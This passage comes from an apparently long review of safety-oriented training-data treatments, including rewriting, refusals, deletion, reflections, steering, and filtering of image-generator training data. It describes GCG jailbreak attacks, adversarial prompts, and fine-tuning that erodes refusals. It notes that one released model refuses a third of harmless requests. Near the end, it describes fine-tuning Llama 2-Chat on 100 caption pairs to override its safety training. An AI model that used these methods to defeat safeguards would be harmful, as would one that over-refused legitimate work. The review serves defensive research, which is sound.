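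They credit moral education with the largest gain, but in their own results it lowered attack success by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for refusals and 10.2 for rewritten pages. They added moral education last, when there was less left to improve, so it might have achieved more if they had added it first.

The comparison has no control model trained on an equal amount of harmless synthetic text, so some of the benefit could come from the extra synthetic data itself. The refusals also closely resemble the behaviour that the test rewards. Training on many refusals should make a model better at refusing, but the results don't show whether it would use fewer slurs or have weaker stereotypes.

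Average benchmark scores stayed within a point of each other. Maini and colleagues warn that training only on safe data risks a significant loss of factual knowledge, but the TriviaQA score fell by only 0.6 points. The score was even lower with the rewritten pages, so this experiment is little evidence that rewriting preserves facts better than deletion does.

### What the 8% figure depends on

Safety Pretraining is best known for cutting attack success from 38.8% to about 8%. Rewriting, refusals and moral education lowered it to 20.0%, and reaching 8% also required tagging unsafe text during pretraining. When Maini and colleagues introduced the tags only during fine-tuning, attack success was about 30%.

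The figure almost certainly depends on SafeBeam too. In the abstract of the conference version, Maini and colleagues describe using the marker to steer the model away from unsafe text during generation. A summary of their results by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, lists attack success after fine-tuning as 8.3% with SafeBeam and 23.0% without it. The 23.0% is second-hand, but if it is right, tagging did not lower attack success under ordinary decoding, since the untagged model scored 20.0%.

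This matters most for developers who release a model's weights, because they can't make other people use SafeBeam. With this method, they should expect attacks to succeed around 20% of the time, which is still about half the rate for the model trained on raw data.

### When to introduce the treated data

Maini and colleagues used the treated data from the beginning of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, tested whether starting later would work better. They pretrained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens each. One model trained from the start on a mixture that included the rewritten pages and refusals. Two others trained only on safe data for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, then switched to the mixture. The fourth trained only on safe data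 throughout.

The best starting point depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary decoding, the safest pretrained models switched after 20% or 60% of training, and the model trained only on safe data was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths problems, starting at about 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting immediately worked best, probably because the model had more time to learn which text the marker goes with.

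The one exception with SafeBeam came when Sam and colleagues attacked the models with GCG, a method that searches for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The models that switched after 20% or 60% resisted these attacks better than the one that started immediately. With ordinary decoding, the starting point made no noticeable difference to how well the models resisted.

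The benchmark results seem to favour an early start.

| Treated data begins | Tokens remaining at that point | TriviaQA (%) | Average of seven benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 0% | 600 billion | 12.7 | 37.2 |
| At 20% | 480 billion | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| At 60% | 240 billion | 5.8 | 35.6 |
| Never | 0 | 6.0 | 36.1 |

However, an earlier start also meant more synthetic data. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this problem but point out that the models with the most synthetic data weren't always the safest. That is a reasonable defence of the safety results, although there could be an ideal amount of synthetic data as well as an ideal time to introduce it. The defence doesn't apply to the TriviaQA scores, which mostly rise with the amount of synthetic data, so timing may not have affected them.

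The TriviaQA scores are also puzzling because they are far below the 33% to 35% that Maini and colleagues reported for models of the same size with a similar training recipe. Safe-only data appears to halve factual knowledge in one study but barely affects it in the other. Different test settings might explain the gap, but for now it would be unwise to assume that deleting harmful text seriously damages a model's knowledge. The timing study also has no model trained on raw data, so it can't show how much knowledge deletion removed.

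### When deletion worked better

The strongest evidence for deletion comes from a much smaller experiment. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained models similar to BERT, an older type of language model that learns by filling in missing words, on about 100 million words from sources such as children's books, film subtitles and Wikipedia. That is roughly as many words as a 13-year-old has heard. Each training run took about 30 GPU-hours, so they could repeat pretraining with different versions of the data.

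Classifiers flagged 3.39% of the sentences as toxic or hateful, which is surprisingly high for a corpus meant to resemble what children hear. In a sample of 200 flagged sentences, Trhlik and colleagues found that the vast majority really were toxic. They compared three treatments:

- **Rewriting:** Llama 3.3 70B rewrote the toxic sentences to keep their meaning. Trhlik and colleagues discarded the 0.42% of sentences that it could not detoxify.
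- **Deletion:** They removed every toxic sentence.
- **Control:** They removed the same number of harmless sentences.

Two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, measured bias by how often a model assigned a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to an anti-stereotypical one. An unbiased model would do so about half the time. Other tests measured the model's ability in grammar and its basic knowledge of the world.

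Rewriting slightly improved the model's ability but reduced its bias only a little. Deletion reduced bias considerably more but slightly harmed ability. The control caused a similar loss of ability without the same reduction in bias, so the smaller corpus can't explain deletion's effect on bias. This design is stronger than the one in Safety Pretraining, which has no equivalent control.

Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriter may have added its own style and biases to the corpus. Another likely reason is that the rewriter had to keep each sentence's meaning, so it could remove a slur but leave the stereotype, just as the conspiracy theory remained in HSPD's rewrite.

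Trhlik and colleagues plot these results over the course of training but do not give exact effect sizes. They repeated a different experiment with four random seeds and found little variation, but they did not repeat the toxicity experiments. They recommend using small models to find promising methods, then testing those methods on larger models.

### Why the two results can both be right

Maini and colleagues counted how often a model complied with harmful requests, while Trhlik and colleagues measured which sentences a model assigned higher probability. A model could learn to refuse requests for racist jokes and still assign stereotypes a higher probability than their opposites. Deleting stereotypes from the training data should reduce that difference, but it doesn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests.

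The rewriters also had different instructions. Llama 3.3 70B had to preserve the meaning of toxic sentences, while the rewriter in Safety Pretraining had to explain what was wrong with harmful pages. Trhlik and colleagues found that another kind of rewriting did reduce bias. They used a model to randomly swap references to race and gender throughout the corpus, which weakened the link between particular groups and topics. The swaps also slightly improved the ability of the model trained on the corpus. Rewriting can evidently reduce bias if it changes the associations that cause it.

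The studies also differed in how much they deleted. Trhlik and colleagues deleted about 3% of sentences, but Maini and colleagues' safe-only dataset excluded every page with a score above 0, which could be a large share of the web. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) took a classifier released by Maini and colleagues and ran it on a different web corpus, where 22.6% of documents scored above 0 but only 4.7% scored 3 or higher. Deleting a few clearly toxic sentences may be harmless even if deleting everything slightly sensitive is not.

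Model size could matter too. Trhlik and colleagues' models were too small to follow instructions or refuse requests, so nobody knows whether recontextualisation would have helped them. Maini and colleagues have not measured stereotypes in their models. Measuring both outcomes on the same models, with both kinds of rewriting and both levels of deletion, would settle much of this.

### Keeping some toxic text on purpose

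Li and colleagues argue that toxic data can even be useful, because a model that represents toxicity clearly is easier to detoxify. Inside a language model, features such as toxicity or politeness correspond roughly to directions in a space with many dimensions. A model has more features than dimensions, so some directions overlap. If $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length 1, then its entanglement is its greatest overlap with any other feature:

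$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

If toxicity has an overlap of 0.8 with informal speech, moving the model's internal state one unit away from toxicity also moves it 0.8 units away from informality, so the model starts to sound stiff. With an overlap of 0.2, the same change would affect its style much less. In a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, Li and colleagues found that a feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew.

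They then trained text-only models with about a billion parameters on a constant amount of C4, a filtered collection of web text, while raising the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25%. Linear classifiers using the models' internal states detected toxicity better in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the one with none, though accuracy improved by only about one percentage point on average.

Before detoxification, the models trained on more 4chan text were generally more toxic. After it, a model trained on 10% 4chan text was less toxic than the model trained only on C4. The table gives Perspective API toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for two sets of prompts. Steering shifts the model's internal state away from toxicity as it generates text.

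| Detoxification | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
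| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Strong steering did more damage to the model with 4chan text. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose to 3.23, compared with 2.88 for the model without it. A fairer comparison uses medium steering for the model with 4chan text, which gave a loss of 2.85. It was still much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8), but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The advantage is therefore less consistent than it looks from the strongest figures. The results for direct preference optimisation are more persuasive because toxicity fell sharply on both sets of prompts, with almost no difference in loss.

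Li and colleagues also tested whether steered models resisted GCG attacks. The attacks succeeded on 38.5% of 200 prompts for the model trained with 4chan text and 46% for the model trained without it. The difference is only 15 prompts, which could easily be due to chance.

Publishing a model trained this way is risky, because a user who turns off the steering gets a model that is more toxic than one trained on clean data. Li and colleagues compared keeping toxic text with leaving it out. They did not test rewritten 4chan posts, so their results don't show whether an explanation of the same material would help as much. They recommend finding the right share of toxic data by experiment, since toxicity after steering began to rise again above 10%. I wouldn't add toxic text to a web dataset based on this study, but it does give a reason not to delete every mildly toxic page.

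### Adding reflections beside harmful text

Another option is to leave a harmful document unchanged and add a comment. Minder and colleagues did this with a 500-billion-token web corpus. They selected every document that Maini and colleagues' classifier scored at 3 or higher, plus an equal amount of harmless text. Together, these made up about 10% of documents. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote a short first-person reflection on each one, guided by a constitution that sets out the values the model should have.

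Each reflection averages 53 tokens and appears at a random point in the document, after a marker that shows the assistant is speaking. The rewriter received only the text before that point. Minder and colleagues also stopped the model from using the reflection to predict the rest of the document, so it still learned the original text as if the reflection were absent. The reflections added only 0.55% to the training data and took about 13,000 GPU-hours to write.

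The experiment compared five models with 3 billion parameters each. One was trained on ordinary data, one on data with the harmful documents filtered out, and the other three on data with reflections added throughout pretraining, only in the final stage, or both. The models with early and late reflections were trained on the same set of tokens. This avoids the main weakness of the timing study, in which an earlier start meant more synthetic data. All five models were then trained on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant reflects in the same way.

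Adding reflections throughout pretraining improved the model's values. It scored 66.7% on a multiple-choice test of whether it followed the constitution, against 55.2% for the model trained on ordinary data. On moral dilemmas unlike those in its training data, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often. Adding reflections only at the end had little effect on either test. The improvement on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, so small experiments may miss this benefit.

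For harmful requests, by contrast, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones, and the conversations used after pretraining had a large effect. For the 3-billion-parameter model with both early and late reflections, attack success was 12% after training on the special conversations and 39% after training on ordinary answers to the same prompts. Among the smaller models, changing the conversations shifted attack success by more than 20 points on average, while the pretraining methods differed by less than nine points when the conversations were the same. For a developer mainly concerned with compliance with harmful requests, improving the instruction data may be a cheaper first step than changing pretraining.

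Early reflections also did not clearly protect refusals from later training. After Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the models on chemistry teaching material, compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data brought the rate back to about 2%. The rise in compliance casts some doubt on the idea that treating pretraining data makes safety permanent, although Maini and colleagues used different data and a different fine-tuning task.

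In the smaller models, placing reflections only beside harmful documents worked less well than placing them beside both harmful and harmless ones. A model that learned from the reflections but not from the harmful documents followed the constitution little better than an ordinary model, so learning from the documents also seems to matter.

Minder and colleagues did not train a matching model on rewritten documents, but they tested the released Safety Pretraining model. It complied with fewer harmful requests than their own small models but refused 33.2% of harmless ones, compared with 13.6% to 17.2% for theirs. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in over-refusal on a different set of 300 harmless requests. When Minder and colleagues retrained the Safety Pretraining model on their own conversations, over-refusal fell to 17.3% but the model complied with more harmful requests, so the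 released model's low attack success rate evidently came partly from refusing too much.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) similarly insert short safety reflections at regular intervals. They report that this made 1.7-billion-parameter models better at recognising unsafe text and harder to attack. In their synthetic environment, where a model can combine safe facts into unsafe behaviour, reflections prevented such behaviour better than filtering or rewriting did. A reflection can teach the model to check what it is doing even when a document contains nothing harmful to rewrite.

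### A rule based on severity

Any rule that depends on severity needs accurate scores, and the available ones are poor. Minder and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check 975 documents that the classifier had scored as 5. It agreed with the score for only 2.7% of them and considered 61% harmless. The false alarms included source code and chemical safety data sheets. A developer should therefore have a stronger model check the flagged documents before choosing a treatment, especially if the treatment is deletion or refusal. Teaching a model to refuse questions about chemical safety, for example, makes it less useful and possibly less safe.

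Once the scores have been checked, the evidence supports roughly the following rule. No study has tested the whole rule, and the column for encoders and image generators is based on how those models work, because none of these experiments included them.

| Material | Language model or image-reading model | CLIP-style encoder or image generator |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images, such as child abuse | Remove | Remove |
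| Severe harm (4–5), such as instructions for an attack | Replace with a refusal and an explanation | Remove |
| Moderate harm (3), such as propaganda | Rewrite with an explanation, or keep and add a reflection | Remove, or write a new caption if the image is harmless |
| Mild harm (1–2), such as an insult in an ordinary caption | Rewrite neutrally or write a new caption | Write a new caption |
| No harm (0) | Keep | Keep |

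One argument for saving mild material is that there is so much of it. In Minder and colleagues' corpus, 17.9% of documents scored 1 or 2, nearly four times as many as scored higher. Deleting them would discard a lot of ordinary writing, and the Safety Pretraining results suggest that it might also make the model less safe. The caption "Idiot cyclist, they're all the same" belongs in this group, and replacing it with a plain description of the photograph would be enough.

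Hateful claims are an exception at any score, because a neutral rewrite will probably preserve them. A developer should add an explanation to the text or, if it is too short for one, delete it. Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that developers who care more about stereotypes than about harmful requests should also delete more.

The right treatment also depends on the training stage. While LLaVA's connector trains, the language model is usually frozen, so refusals and explanations would have little effect on how it answers. At that stage, a developer can delete the few toxic pairs or give harmless images new captions. Refusals and explanations are more useful in instruction tuning, when the language model learns to respond to an image and a question.

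## What cleaned training images do to image generators

Released image generators differ in data, design and training, so comparing them can't show what cleaning the data achieves. In *No Safe Dose* (May 2026, substantially revised in November), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same text-to-image model repeatedly and changed only its training images. They cleaned the data by deleting images, so their results don't show what recaptioning or editing them would do.

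The 7.94 million training images were already synthetic, made mostly with the image generators FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard still flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) as unsafe, which is close to the contamination rate of the web images in the LLaVA audit.

### The seven training sets

The model, PRX, has 1.2 billion parameters and uses a frozen text encoder, T5-Gemma, to process prompts. Friedrich and colleagues trained a copy on each of seven datasets for 100,000 steps, with 256 images per step. Each copy then generated one image for each of 10,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 1,000 were safe and 9,000 were adversarial, meaning likely to produce unsafe images. The researchers used LlavaGuard to evaluate the images.

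| Training images | Unsafe share | Number of unsafe images | Unsafe outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6 |
| 7.94 million (original) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6 |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000 | 25.5 |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000 | 26.4 |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5 |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5 |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2 |

In the two largest datasets, the extra unsafe images are duplicates of the original 96,000.

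More contamination led to more unsafe outputs, but the effect levelled off. Going from 0% to 1.2% added about four percentage points, while going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. A developer with a badly contaminated dataset would therefore gain little by halving the contamination and would need to get close to zero. Friedrich and colleagues summarise the pattern with a curve, where $p$ is the unsafe share and $q$ the rate of unsafe outputs, both in per cent:

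$$q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6\,\frac{p^{1.16}}{1.2^{1.16} + p^{1.16}}$$

On this curve, contamination of 1.2% produces half the maximum effect. The curve has four adjustable numbers, and the experiment covered only four levels of contamination, so the good fit is weak evidence for the curve's exact shape.

### Proportion, count and exposure

Two of the datasets contain the same 96,000 unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs was 20.6% when these images made up 1.2% of the training data and rose to 26.2% when they made up 9.6%. Cutting their number to 12,100 while keeping their share at 1.2% made no statistically significant difference, so the proportion of unsafe images seems to matter more than the count. The model trained on 100,000 images is an exception, and Friedrich and colleagues suspect that such a small dataset made it worse in general.

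Every model processed 25.6 million images in total, so training on a small dataset repeated each image many times. Whatever the size of its dataset, a model processed unsafe images about 310,000 times at 1.2% contamination and about 2.5 million times at 9.6%. The proportion of unsafe images and the total exposure to them therefore rose together in the main experiment.

To separate the effect of the contamination rate from that of total exposure, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model for twice as long on data with 0.6% contamination. Its unsafe rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% throughout the second half of training and ended at 18.8%. The model with 1.2% contamination, which had the same total exposure, scored 20.0% on the same 4,000 prompts. That gap could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The flat rate over eight successive checkpoints is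 better evidence that extra exposure did little, though it comes from a single training run. The pattern may not hold for text, because *Homeopathic Learning* reports that both the size of the training set and the poisoned fraction mattered.

If the proportion of unsafe training images is what matters, adding safe images should also reduce unsafe outputs. Adding about seven million safe images while keeping the same 96,000 unsafe ones lowered the share of unsafe outputs from 26.2% to 20.6%. Deleting the unsafe images lowered it further, to 16.6%, and would cost much less than generating millions of new images.

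### Ordinary and adversarial prompts

The overall rates depend heavily on the mix of prompts. For the model trained on cleaned data, 1.2% of images from safe prompts were unsafe, as were 18.3% of those from adversarial prompts:

$$0.1 \times 1.2\% + 0.9 \times 18.3\% \approx 16.6\%$$

If only one prompt in a hundred were adversarial, the same model's overall rate would be about 1.4%.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs, safe prompts (%) | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts (%) |
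|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2 | 18.3 |
| 1.2% | 0.9 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 28.2 |
| 9.6% | 0.5 | 29.2 |

Contamination made no measurable difference on safe prompts, where Friedrich and colleagues attribute the rate of about 1% to classifier noise. But 1,000 safe prompts are too few to detect a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point, which could matter to a service that generates millions of images a day.

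Cleaning the original data cut the unsafe rate on adversarial prompts from 22.8% to 18.3%, or by about a fifth. Friedrich and colleagues emphasise a reduction of about 35%, but that compares the cleaned data with the dataset they had enriched to 5% contamination. For a developer whose data has about 1% contamination, a fifth is the more realistic estimate.

Cleaning the training data had little effect on the measured quality of generated images. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 28.1 with cleaned data and 27.9 with the original data. ImageReward, a model that predicts human preferences, gave scores of −1.23 and −1.19, respectively. A large drop in quality would have been surprising, because the filter removed only 1.2% of the images.

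These were also weak generators. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports an ImageReward of 0.20 for SDXL, a much older model, on captions from news photographs. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ. A stronger generator might have more quality to lose.

### Why "17-fold amplification" misleads

Friedrich and colleagues divide the share of outputs that were unsafe (20.6%) by the share of training images that were unsafe (1.2%) and call the result a "17-fold amplification". Four fifths of the unsafe output rate remained after the unsafe images were removed, although the term makes those images sound responsible for all of it. The same calculation for the cleaned data would give an infinite amplification. The ratio also depends on the adversarial prompts. On safe prompts, the model's unsafe rate was 0.9%, lower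 than the share of unsafe images in its training data.

The choice of classifier matters just as much. Three other classifiers scored the same training images and outputs.

| Judge | Training images flagged (%) | Outputs flagged, original data (%) | Ratio | Outputs flagged, cleaned data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.21 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 16.6 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1.72 | 22.9 | 13.3 | 19.3 |
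| Stable Diffusion Safety Checker | 2.43 | 12.0 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 12.76 | 11.0 | 0.9 | 9.2 |

Llama Guard 3's ratings showed no amplification, but all four judges rated fewer outputs unsafe after cleaning, with drops of 1.8 to 4.0 points. The agreement matters because LlavaGuard both filtered the data and graded the models, and some of the researchers also built LlavaGuard.

No human labels confirm the unsafe rates. *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) checked LlavaGuard together with NudeNet, a nudity detector, against human labels for 250 generated images. The pair wrongly flagged 10% of the safe images and missed 11% of the unsafe ones. If LlavaGuard made errors at those rates on the adversarial prompts, the 18.3% for the cleaned data would correspond to a true rate of about 10.5%.

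### What remains at zero contamination

Friedrich and colleagues call the 16.6% a floor. To test whether unsafe images that LlavaGuard had missed could explain it, they trained new models on data that had passed stricter or different filters.

| Training data | Number of images | Unsafe outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, safe according to all four judges | 6.69 million | 13.6 |
| Synthetic, safe according to all four judges | 769,000 | 13.8 |
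| Synthetic, safe according to LlavaGuard | 769,000 | 15.3 |
| Synthetic, safe according to LlavaGuard | 7.85 million | 16.6 |
| Real, safe according to LlavaGuard | 1.49 million | 23.1 |

The joint filter discarded 14.7% of the images that LlavaGuard had passed, but the floor fell by only three points. Most of the discarded images were probably harmless, since a majority of the other three judges flagged only 1.0% of the images LlavaGuard had passed. In the main experiment, a similar amount of contamination added about four points, so harmful images that LlavaGuard missed could explain the three-point drop but not the rest of the floor.

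The size of that drop may be partly due to chance. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model on the cleaned data with different random seeds, and the five resulting models had average unsafe rates from 14.5% to 19.3%. Five models trained on the original data had averages from 21.6% to 22.0%, so cleaning seems to help, but how much is uncertain. The published grid of these results seems to contain a copying error, because its first row and first column are identical for both datasets.

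The real images came from MONET, the web collection that Aubin and colleagues had already filtered for safety. The higher floor of 23.1% could come from using real rather than synthetic images, or from differences in the collections' subject matter and captions. Friedrich and colleagues did not test these separately. The smaller number of real images probably doesn't explain the higher floor, since the model trained on 769,000 synthetic images had a much lower rate.

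Some of the images still flagged as unsafe may just be badly drawn. After a quarter of its training, the model learning from cleaned data had an unsafe rate of 33.5%, about twice its final rate. It is unlikely to have learned more about violence or nudity by then than by the end of training, so LlavaGuard was probably flagging half-formed bodies and other distortions. In a separate test, Friedrich and colleagues noticed that artifacts in a damaged model's images caused the judge to flag them. They have released the generated images to other researchers, so a team could check this by having people label a sample, without training a model.

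The floor also understates what a persistent user could obtain, because repeating the same prompt was often enough to get an unsafe image. Friedrich and colleagues took 256 of the test prompts and generated 16 images for each with the model trained on cleaned data. About 2% of the prompts produced an unsafe image every time, and another 40% did so at least once but not every time.

Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP tuned to steer away from unsafe content, lowered the minimum level of unsafe output more than any filter did.

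| Text encoder | Unsafe outputs, cleaned data (%) | Unsafe outputs, original data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma | 16.6 | 20.6 |
| CLIP | 14.7 | 18.5 |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6 | 13.0 |

With SafeCLIP as the encoder, the model trained on the original data was safer than either model trained on cleaned data. Friedrich and colleagues credit SafeCLIP with lowering the floor by 42%, but this compares it with T5-Gemma, a different kind of encoder. Compared with ordinary CLIP, the reduction is about 35%. Both CLIP-based models had an ImageReward of around −1.48, lower than the T5-Gemma model's, so the safety tuning did not cause the difference.

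### Whether the model combines safe parts

In the May version, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the floor in the unsafe rate on the text encoder, which had been trained separately on web text. They tested this for the November revision. They averaged the encoder's vectors for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, took the difference as an "unsafe direction", and removed it from the information that reached the image model. The unsafe rate was 15.6% before the change and 16.8% after, a difference within the margin of error. They now suspect the generative backbone, the part that draws the picture. A model that has learned knives, people and red liquid from harmless images may be able to combine them into an image of a stabbing.

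The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect. The test ruled out one simple feature of the encoder, but the SafeCLIP results show that the encoder has a large influence. *TIDIER* (2026) also argues that a single unsafe direction cannot detect hate that comes only from a combination.

Other experiments confirm that image generators can make unsafe combinations. In *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 generators prompts that joined two harmless things, such as a syringe and white powder. The generators that followed prompts more faithfully tended to produce more unsafe images, and some weaker ones seemed safe only because they failed to draw both things. However, these generators may have been trained on images of the same combinations. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and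 colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, using a harmless stand-in for the illegal material. They found that filtering out one component concept gave limited protection and made the models less general.

Two results from *No Safe Dose* fit the explanation poorly. Larger models should generally be better at combining concepts, but tripling the model's size to 3.6 billion parameters left the floor almost unchanged, at 16.3%. Nudity prompts also produced the most unsafe images of any category, 154 of the 609 that Friedrich and colleagues examined. Nudity is harder to assemble from harmless parts than a crime scene is, unless those parts include nearly nude figures that passed the filter.

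A direct test of whether the model combines safe parts into unsafe images would need two training sets of equal size. One would show knives and injured people, but never in the same picture, and the other would leave out knives. If the model does combine safe parts, it should produce stabbings on request far more often after training on the set with knives. Researchers could also search the cleaned data for close matches to the unsafe outputs. Finding many would suggest that the filters had missed unsafe images.

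### Which kinds of harm respond to cleaning

The effect of cleaning varied by category. The last three columns of this table give each category's unsafe images as a percentage of all outputs.

| Category | Share of the 96,000 unsafe training images (%) | Outputs at 0% contamination | Outputs at 1.2% | Outputs at 9.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 27.9 | 2.71 | 4.54 | 5.07 |
| Violence | 14.3 | 4.98 | 5.47 | 7.11 |
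| Sexual content | 13.7 | 2.39 | 3.20 | 3.88 |
| Weapons and substance abuse | 37.5 | 2.92 | 3.72 | 3.68 |
| Hate | 3.2 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Self-harm | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.60 |

The original level of contamination affected nudity most. Weapons and substance abuse made up the largest share of the unsafe training images but added only 0.8 points, so the number of flagged images is a poor guide to what a developer should remove first. Hate and self-harm were slightly less common at 1.2% contamination than at zero.

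Both rose at 9.6%, but that dataset is unnatural because Friedrich and colleagues added the same number of duplicates from each of the nine categories. Only about 190 of the original images showed self-harm, so each of those must have appeared roughly 400 times.

Friedrich and colleagues think that drawing nudity requires specific visual knowledge, while hate depends more on context. This is plausible, but the classifiers may also have missed much of the hate. Giakoumoglou and colleagues had people label 1,500 images from five other generators and compared the labels with the results of three automated moderation tools. OpenAI's moderation service detected 4% of the hateful images and Amazon's Rekognition detected 7%. ShieldGemma detected 56%, but most of the images it flagged were not hateful, and it did no better than chance on sexual content.

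Giakoumoglou and colleagues did not test LlavaGuard, which may be more accurate on hateful images. They found that about 72% of images from self-harm prompts contained violence, while only 34% showed recognisable self-harm. LlavaGuard assigns each image one category, so it may count some self-harm as violence.

### Fine-tuning on safe images

Developers usually fine-tune an image generator to make its pictures more attractive. Friedrich and colleagues did this with about 3,100 images from Alchemist, a collection chosen for visual quality. All four judges rated every training image safe, but the rate of unsafe outputs still rose for every model.

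| Unsafe share of pretraining images | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6 | 25.3 | 8.7 |
| 1.2% | 20.6 | 26.6 | 6.0 |
| 5% | 25.5 | 29.9 | 4.4 |
| 9.6% | 26.4 | 32.2 | 5.8 |

With fine-tuning, the gap between the cleanest and most contaminated data narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces the benefit of cleaning but doesn't erase it. The gap between the cleaned and original data, which is more relevant to most developers, shrank by about two thirds, from 4.0 points to 1.3.

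They suggest that fine-tuning made the images more realistic, which led the judge to flag more of them. The high floor for the model trained on real photographs supports this idea, since Alchemist also consists of real images. Fine-tuning on ordinary synthetic images that are equally safe would be a useful control.

The original schedule trained the model on each image about 1,600 times, which is extreme. But a run one twentieth as long produced the same 8.7-point rise, from 15.8% to 24.5%, on a smaller set of prompts. The SafeCLIP model's rate rose by a similar amount, from 9.2% to 18.6%, so that model kept its advantage of about six points.

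Alam and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning also weakened many of the safety methods that developers apply to finished image generators, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, so cleaned pretraining data is not unusually fragile. Cleaning the data still left the fine-tuned image generator slightly safer. In contrast, Maini and colleagues' text model trained only on the safest pages complied with more harmful requests than the one trained on raw data.

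### Replications and untested stages

As of early December 2026, no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment, but evidence from released generators is consistent with some of its results. *InGuard* (2026) tested five recent generators and reports unsafe images for 30% to 77% of pornographic prompts and 72% to 91% of gore prompts, but for no more than about 3% of harmless prompts. Strong modern generators thus show the same divide between ordinary and adversarial use as the experiment did. *InGuard* acknowledges that these rates can't be used to determine how much pretraining filters helped.

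Friedrich and colleagues also tested 17 openly available generators released between October 2022 and early 2026. The unsafe rate rose by about six points a year. Hate and self-harm rose most steeply, while nudity stayed flat, possibly because developers filter it more carefully than other harms. Newer models draw more realistically and follow prompts more closely, so the overall rise doesn't prove that their training data became worse.

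The controlled results come from one family of models and fewer than nine million distinct images, far fewer than commercial developers use. The classifiers' definition of "unsafe" is not a legal one. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to the images it generates. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to Stable Diffusion 3, but because that model was already trained, the paper can't show whether cleaned pretraining data makes reinforcement learning more effective.

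It is also untested whether a developer could instead edit the 96,000 flagged images into safe ones and keep them in the dataset. The model would then learn safe ways to draw the scenes that adversarial prompts describe, which it cannot learn if the developer deletes the images.

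## Fine-tuning on synthetic pairs of safe and unsafe examples

Developers often start from a model that someone else has already trained, when it is too late to clean the training data. They can still fine-tune the model, for example by having a generative model produce unsafe examples and training on each one alongside a safe counterpart. This detoxifies the model rather than the data, and half of the synthetic data is deliberately toxic.

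Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for CLIP in *Safe-CLIP*. Many image-reading models use CLIP's image encoder, and early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text encoder, so a CLIP fine-tuned this way could make both kinds of model safer.

### How Poppi and colleagues built ViSU

Their dataset, ViSU (short for Visual Safe-Unsafe), contains 165,000 sets of four items: a safe image, a safe caption, an unsafe caption and an unsafe image. The safe half comes from MS-COCO, the collection of ordinary photographs. They made the unsafe half as follows:

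1. They assembled 100 pairs of safe and unsafe captions, some handwritten and some generated, covering twenty categories such as hate, nudity, theft and weapons.
2. They fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, to turn safe captions into unsafe ones. The 100 pairs were enough to override its safety training.
3. They had this model write two unsafe versions of each caption. They scored each version on whether GPT-3.5 considered it unsafe and on how close it stayed to the original, then used direct preference optimisation to favour the better one.
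4. The tuned model rewrote the COCO captions, and an image generator that readily produces unsafe pictures drew the results.

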